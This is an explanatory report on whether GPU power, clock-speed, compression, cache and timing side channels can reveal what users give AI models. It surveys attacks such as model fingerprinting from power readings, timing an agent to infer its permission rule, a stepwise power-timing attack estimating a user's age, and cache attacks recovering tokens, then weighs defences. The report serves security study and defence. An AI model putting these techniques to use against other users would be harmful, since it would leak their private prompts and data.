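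This was a single run with five timed calls per case, always in the same order, and the researchers recorded neither power nor clock speed. The run is good evidence that the values can matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence about why. Throttling is the obvious possible cause. In a separate test, Tao and colleagues held B300s at their power limit with very large multiplications of different shapes. Between shapes, the median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and the speed of calculation fell roughly in proportion, from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion operations per second. But that test loaded the GPU for several seconds at a time. The calls in the table lasted only 19 to 32 ms each, and the GPU may not have reached its limit so quickly.

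Whether a time difference arises in practice depends on how often AI workloads reach a limit, and they appear to do so regularly. *CompPow* (2026) found that power constrained the matrix multiplications it studied, but not all-gather, a step in which GPUs exchange data. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power measurements from AI workloads, includes three language models answering requests on an H100. The GPU's clock was set to 1,980 MHz but throttled to a median of 1,830 MHz.

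### How much of the effect remains with real models

The large effects come from comparing random numbers with zeros, constants or sorted values. A trained language model's weights are varied and unsorted, so they are much more like the random numbers. Gregersen and colleagues suggest rearranging the weights to save power, which is possible because the order of the neurons in a layer does not affect the result.

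The difference between two kinds of random weights is a better guide. On the B300, uniformly distributed weights took 2.0% longer than normally distributed ones in the grouped multiplication and 4.5% longer in the single one. On the A100, changing the spread of random values hardly affected power. So most of the 39% disappears once both matrices contain varied numbers. At most a few per cent remains, and some of that may be noise in a single run.

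The difference is probably even smaller for a user's data, because when a model answers two different questions, its weights stay the same and only the activations change. None of these matrix experiments compared two prompts on the same trained model, so there is no measured figure. The averages should be close, though, since each multiplication involves many activations and most language models repeatedly rescale them to a similar range. The pixel attacks avoided this averaging by copying one pixel millions of times.

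Power use may depend more on the input in networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces every negative activation with zero. The share of zeros varies with the input, and more zeros generally mean less power. The size of this effect for real inputs is an open question.

LLM-PowerTrace measured real models but varied the number format rather than the content. Across five models on A100 and H200 GPUs, mean power fell from 576 W with 16-bit weights to 533 W with 8-bit weights and 505 W with 4-bit weights. Storing the models' working memory of the conversation (the KV cache) in 8 bits lowered mean power from 574 to 559 W. These results show that a change of settings can shift power by more than the likely difference between two prompts. Because shorter formats also reduce the amount of data the GPU has to move, the results do not isolate the effect of the values themselves.

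### Compression that a program has to request

Nvidia introduced what it calls compute data compression with the A100, and Nvidia advertised up to four times the DRAM bandwidth. Unlike the compression in GPU.zip, it is not transparent to software. The documentation for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general calculations on GPUs, describes these steps:

1. The program asks whether the GPU supports compressible memory.
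2. It reserves memory with a low-level function, cuMemCreate, and sets an option that requests compression.
3. It checks whether the memory it received is in fact compressible.

The third step is necessary because the option is only a hint, according to Nvidia's *CUmemAllocationProp_v1 Struct Reference*. An early version of that page, *CUmemAllocationProp Struct Reference*, already described compression as something to request and warned that it could overload the hardware that manages it.

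Once a program requests it, the feature works much like the graphics compression. According to Nvidia's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Hopper GPU Architecture*, which covers the H100's generation, the hardware chooses between several algorithms, or uses none if it finds no suitable pattern. DRAM traffic would then depend on the data's content, as it did for images.

How well this works on the A100 is less clear. Nvidia had advertised a gain of up to fourfold, but two users on its forum measured gains of 1% to 2% with the company's sample program, which does simple arithmetic on a long list of numbers. *Compute data compression in Ampere A100* reports 1.313 terabytes per second with compressible memory and 1.300 without. *Compute data compression does not work* reports 1.300 and 1.276.

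A possible reason appears in a sample-code comment quoted by a participant in *How to use L2 compression?*. According to the comment, only a memory copy can put the initial data into a compressible buffer on GPUs of the A100's generation. The participant concluded that the hardware compresses data only as it arrives from the CPU's memory. If so, an A100 would not compress the activations it calculates itself, even if the program had requested compression.

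Ordinary PyTorch programs do not appear to request compressible memory. PyTorch's *When does fragmentation occur in the CUDA caching allocator?* (2026) describes a mode in which the library gets its memory from cudaMalloc, a function that takes a size and has no setting for compression. PyTorch has a second mode, called expandable segments. Tao and colleagues tested the current version of PyTorch on a B300 and found that, where they could query the memory behind an ordinary array of numbers, it was not marked as compressible. Ordinary PyTorch programs make up a large part of AI software, but a company that writes its own inference program could turn compression on to save bandwidth.

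Such a program would have compressible data. *Buddy Compression* (Erez, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a compression scheme that would let GPUs hold larger workloads, and reports that data from neural-network training shrank by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Its scheme differs from Nvidia's, and the average doesn't show how much compressibility would vary between two users' inputs.

Two other Nvidia features are easy to confuse with this one. The GPU.zip pixel attack worked on two Nvidia graphics cards while Chrome was drawing images, whereas the CUDA rules cover memory used for calculations. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs also have a decompression engine, which unpacks data that software has already compressed. A program must set a flag to prepare memory for this engine too, as Nvidia's example code shows.

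### Memory traffic without compression

DRAM traffic can depend on the data even when nothing is compressed. Ujeniya noticed this on the A40, where the profiling tool reported no cache compression. The GPU moved less data for random matrices than for regular ones, the reverse of the pattern in GPU.zip.

He attributes the difference in traffic to clock speed. Random numbers lower the clock speed, and he suggests that the GPU's threads then find more of the data they need still in the cache, so they request less from DRAM. The A100 results fit this explanation, since all three kinds of matrix ran at the same speed and caused the same traffic. An observer who saw the A40's memory traffic but not its clock speed could therefore mistake throttling for compression.

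## Whether these channels could reveal what users give an AI model

A web page that steals pixels can choose the computation, reduce the secret to one bit, repeat that bit millions of times for as long as needed, and calibrate its measurements on pixels it already knows. Someone trying to learn what other people type into an AI model can rarely do all four, so the pixel attacks alone don't show that prompts are at risk.

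Whether these channels could reveal what a user gives a model depends most on the attacker's position. The table compares a program on the device where the user runs the model, someone who rents part of the same cloud GPU, and a customer who uses the same AI service over the internet.

| | Program on the user's device | Tenant on the same GPU | Remote customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the computation | No | No | Only in their own requests |
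| Reduces the secret to one bit | Only by comparing known candidates | Only by comparing known candidates | Only by comparing known candidates |
| Makes the secret run again | No | No | Only a fixed system prompt |
| Calibrates on known inputs | Yes, with a published model | Yes, with a published model | Partly, with their own requests |
| Can measure | Shared cache, clock speed, total load | GPU power and temperature, delays to their own work | Response time |

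A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator adds to every request. Calibration is the easiest advantage for an attacker to obtain, because anyone can run a published model on the same type of hardware and record how it behaves on known inputs.

### Identifying the model

Early attacks on neural networks targeted the model's design rather than the user's data. Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2019), in *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs*, ran a spy program on the same Nvidia GPU as a neural network. The program read performance counters, which count events such as cache misses. It could read only its own counts, but the network's activity changed them enough to reveal the network's internal structure. Nvidia published a security advisory, and newer GPUs often disable these counters or require administrator rights to read them.

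Power and temperature readings remained available. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read both about seven times a second with Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, which needs no special rights. They recorded an A40, a data-centre GPU, for 120 seconds at a time while it continuously ran one of eight published language models. A small neural network trained on these recordings identified which of four families the model belonged to 89% of the time on average. Within the two families they examined further, it always got the number of layers or attention heads right. Accuracy stayed close to 89% when other programs also used the GPU.

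The attack recovered nothing about the models' inputs, and it leaked information slowly. Even if it always identified the right model out of eight, it would leak only three bits in two minutes, or 0.025 bits per second.

Other readings reveal activity more than content. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues) found that a program without administrator rights could read an RTX 3080's memory clock speed. The speed rose from 405 to 9,251 MHz even when another program launched an empty kernel, so it showed that someone was using the GPU but not what data they were processing. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a similar leak between two virtual machines on a Google Cloud computer, through counters for NVLink, the connection between Nvidia GPUs. The researchers had set up both virtual machines themselves. A real attacker would first have to get a virtual machine on the same computer as the victim's.

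Timing can also reveal how much a user wrote. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *PAGE404* (2026), the running time of Google's small Gemma 3 1B model rose linearly with the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer. The attack used delays in moving memory between the CPU and GPU to detect when processing started and ended, then estimated the prompt and answer lengths from those times. It assumed that the model handled one request at a time.

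### Learning something about the input

The strongest results on shared GPUs come from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. The choice of experts depends on the input, so the amount of work can too. An attacker can look for that variation instead of the much smaller differences in power draw from processing different numbers.

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used this to find out whether an AI agent was following a rule to ask the user before taking consequential actions or a rule to act first. The attacker's program ran on the same A100 GPU and repeatedly timed a short kernel of its own, which took longer whenever the agent was working. The attacker had already recorded the same tasks under both rules.

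From two requests per task, the attack identified the rule with 94% accuracy. It was 89% accurate even on tasks where the agent made the same decision under either rule, so the timing leaked information that could not be inferred from the decision. An accuracy of 94% corresponds to about 0.68 bits per task by the formula used for pixels. The attacker's constant timing slowed the agent from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds per request, so two requests took about 15 seconds and the leak rate was roughly 0.045 bits per second. That is about half the rate of Taneja and colleagues' pixel attack on the graphics card where it ran fastest.

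A threefold slowdown might alert the operator. When the attacker measured less often, the agent took 3.8 seconds per request, but accuracy fell to 62.5%. The test software also ran each expert as a separate job. Many AI services combine the experts into a fixed sequence of kernels, which may hide the difference.

*MoEcho* (2025) describes a more detailed attack on an Nvidia A6000. Performance counters showed how much work each expert received, and a cache for memory addresses revealed most of the order in which the experts ran. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such observations were enough to infer attributes of prompts and reconstruct generated text.

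Fu, Liu and colleagues themselves used GPU power readings to estimate a user's age. Their model, IBM's Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, combines experts with a recurrent state, a fixed-size numerical summary of the conversation so far. The model ran in one partition of an A100, and an ordinary account read the power of the whole GPU every 20 milliseconds (ms). The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker asks the service to process eight public tokens as a continuation of the victim's private session, together with 15 copies of a session whose content is known.
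2. The private session may choose experts that the known ones do not, which gives the GPU extra work.
3. The service repeats the batch 20 times, and the attacker notes when the GPU's power drops at the end.
4. The attacker runs a batch containing only known sessions and compares the two times.
5. After doing this with four different known sessions, the attacker converts the time differences into an estimate of the user's age.

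The age estimates were wrong by 9.64 years on average, compared with 11.33 years for always guessing the median age. In a more controlled version, where only the recurrent state differed between users, the average error was 7.78 years. Each person's estimate used eight 40-second recordings, which total more than five minutes.

This attack leaked a small amount of personal information, but the service gave the attacker an unusual ability to add text to other people's sessions. The attacker could therefore choose the computation and repeat it, as a pixel attacker can. The attack also used the power readings only for timing and inferred nothing from the level of power itself.

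Another experiment in the same paper did use the power level. The researchers programmed a chip to read a model's recurrent state in the same order for everyone, so that only the numbers differed. From the chip's power use, they identified which of four private facts the state contained for 49 of 64 people, where guessing would be right for about 16. This is the same kind of leak as in Hertzbleed, but with data from a language model. However, they measured the power directly on a circuit board, repeated each step 64 times and averaged 25 runs for each test recording.

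### Reading words on the user's own device

The most detailed software attack works on a user's own computer. In *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary background program with no special rights recovered words from language models running on the GPU of an Apple M1.

A language model starts by looking up each token in a large table, so the memory address it reads depends on the token. On the M1, these reads leave traces in the last-level cache. The attacker's program fills this cache with its own data, as in the cache attacks on pixels, but then checks which parts of that data the lookup displaced.

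Each check narrows a token down to one of 128 or 256 groups, depending on the model, and the attacker uses prior knowledge to choose among the tokens in that group. To find a sensitive word in a prompt, the attacker used a list of 1,000 diseases or 100 stock symbols and picked the right entry 76% to 81% of the time. To read the model's answer, the attacker considered only the 3,000 most common tokens and used another copy of the same model to find the most likely one in each group. This recovered 71% to 85% of the tokens. When the attacker could use the GPU to fill the cache, accuracy rose to as much as 95% for words in prompts and 89% for answers.

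The two models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, are very small by current standards, but larger models use the same kind of table. The attack exploits a memory access that depends on secret data, which constant-time code would avoid. It needs neither compression nor throttling.

Xu and colleagues did not test the attack from a web page. A page could probably use the CPU's clock speed to tell when a local model is busy, because it would only need to detect a change in total load. A malicious phone app may have an easier option, since it can use Pixnapping to copy an AI conversation from the screen.

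An attacker with physical access can learn much more. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed a magnetic probe beneath the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, while it ran a language model on its CPU. They could tell with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words the model was producing. For words they had not recorded in advance, they ranked the right token among the top 100 of 128,256 possible tokens in 67% of cases. They also recovered the general meaning of prompts.

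The probe recorded about 11 million samples during a 22.5 ms calculation. A program that reads GPU power every 20 ms gets about one reading in that time. A processor's electrical activity can contain enough information to identify words, but software sensors are far too slow to capture most of it.

### An information budget

The leak rates of the pixel attacks give a rough idea of what an attacker could learn during one request. Identifying one of 1,000 diseases takes 10 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 contains up to 17 bits, so a prompt of 50 tokens contains up to 850. Real text is partly predictable, so the table assumes that an attacker with a good language model needs only four bits per token, or 200 for the whole prompt. An uncompressed colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits.

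| Secret | GPU clock speed, 0.083 bits/s | CPU clock speed, 1.10 bits/s | Compression, 4.02 bits/s | CPU cache, 267 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 diseases | 2 minutes | 9 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Predictable 50-token prompt | 40 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Unpredictable 50-token prompt | 2.8 hours | 13 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| 32-by-32 colour image | 3.4 days | 6.2 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.5 minutes |

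The first three rates are the best results for each channel, and the last is from O'Connell and colleagues' attack on browser filters that run on the CPU. At the compression rate, a ten-second request would leak 40 bits, which is enough to identify a disease from the list but only a fifth of the bits needed to recover the predictable prompt.

Even this overstates what an attacker could do, because the rates for the clock-speed and compression channels depend on copying one pixel millions of times. Without that amplification, they would probably be much lower.

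Batching usually lowers the signal-to-noise ratio further. AI services process many users' requests together, and a power reading covers all of them. Suppose a batch contains the victim's request and 32 others, and each changes the power by a similar but independent amount. The other requests then produce noise about 5.7 times as large as the signal (the square root of 32), and the attacker would need to average 32 readings, each with different other requests in the batch, to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. But an attacker who controls the rest of the batch can use it as a reference, as Fu, Liu and colleagues did with their 15 known sessions.

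Prior knowledge helps the attacker in every setting. PolicySniff needed only one bit because the attacker knew both possible rules, much as Pixnapping needed only a few pixels to identify each digit of a login code. There are too many possible free-form questions for this to work, but the range of possible topics may be small enough.

Repeated measurement helps an attacker most against a system prompt, which a popular service may process millions of times. A user's prompt usually arrives once, although the model uses it again for every token of a long answer. Repeating a measurement only makes the attacker more certain of the same fact. To learn a new one, the attacker has to change something, as the BREACH attack did with each new guess.

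### A customer who sees only response times

Hertzbleed worked remotely because the key stayed the same and the attackers could test each bit with their own message. A customer of an AI service cannot combine their text with another user's prompt in this way. They could combine it with the system prompt, but any timing difference would probably be a few per cent at most, and delays from other requests and the network could easily hide it. None of these experiments recovered a prompt remotely through clock speed or compression.

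The software has easier remote channels. Some services save the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts with the same text. Fu, Liu and colleagues describe earlier research that used response times to detect this reuse between users. They also describe PromptPeek, an attack that reconstructed other users' prompts from changes in the order a server answered requests.

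Alhalawani and colleagues describe another attack, Whisper Leak, in which someone watching the user's network traffic infers the topic of a prompt from the size and timing of encrypted packets as the answer arrives. The attack works whatever hardware runs the model.

### How far the pixel attacks are a precedent

There are good reasons to take the precedent seriously. AI computations use different amounts of power on different data, and GPUs running them often reach their power limits. The experiments with direct measurements show that private information reaches the power supply and the surrounding magnetic field. Browser makers didn't foresee that harmless image effects could amplify a single pixel, and AI services may have features that do something similar, such as letting a program add text to a stored session. An attacker may need only a few bits to learn something sensitive, such as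 a diagnosis.

No software attack described here recovered the text of a prompt through data-dependent clock speed or compression. Most of the software attacks on AI models instead use which experts run, which addresses the model reads, or how long the answer is. The compression channel has a further obstacle on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, where ordinary PyTorch programs don't appear to request compressible memory.

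The evidence suggests that the risk on shared GPUs is limited. Another user of the same GPU may learn which model is running, roughly how long a prompt is, or which of a few known alternatives it contains. Reading free-form text from GPU power or clock speed would require a way to amplify the signal, which nobody has yet found in an ordinary AI service. A program on the user's own device is a greater danger, because it can read individual words through the cache.

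### Defences for AI services

Operators can stop tenants from reading the GPU's sensors. Nvidia told Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should disable these readings for confidential computing and for Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a data-centre GPU into partitions with their own processing units and memory. Operators do not always do this. On the A100 that Fu, Liu and colleagues used, an ordinary program with access to only one small partition could read the whole GPU's power draw.

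Blocking the sensors would stop Energon and the age attack, but not PolicySniff, which times only its own work. Naghibijouybari and colleagues suggested limiting how often programs can take readings or how precise those readings are. Limiting how often may not be enough to stop the age attack, because in one test the extra work delayed the drop in power by about a second on average, which a few readings per second could detect.

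Sensor readings also have legitimate uses. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes earlier work that used one reading per second to check whether a data centre was training a language model, which could help enforce international rules on AI. Operators can restrict tenants' access to the sensors without preventing such checks, because an inspector could use a separate probe on the GPU's power supply, as the paper proposes.

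MIG partitions block some attacks. PolicySniff's timing program, for example, detected nothing from a neighbouring partition. But they still share a power supply and a connection to the rest of the computer, and Miao and colleagues sent hidden messages between partitions through that connection. Giving each customer a whole GPU means no other customer shares the chip, although NVBleed found leaks between separate GPUs in the same computer.

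Confidential computing protects data from the cloud operator and other tenants by encrypting it and isolating the program that uses it. But the processor must decrypt the data to compute with it, so power use and running time can still depend on the content. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, warns that another tenant may also be able to observe the sequence of memory accesses as a model generates text. It adds that researchers have not systematically studied such leaks for language models.

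AI developers can also remove the differences at their source. In hardware simulations, Fu, Shao and colleagues found that padding the work to a constant amount hid the agent's rule but added extra activity. In another test, they took the rule out of the prompt and had a separate program apply it after the model had run. The timing attack then failed because the model's calculations no longer depended on the rule. This method suits a fixed rule about when to ask for permission, but not a user's question, which the model has to process to answer.
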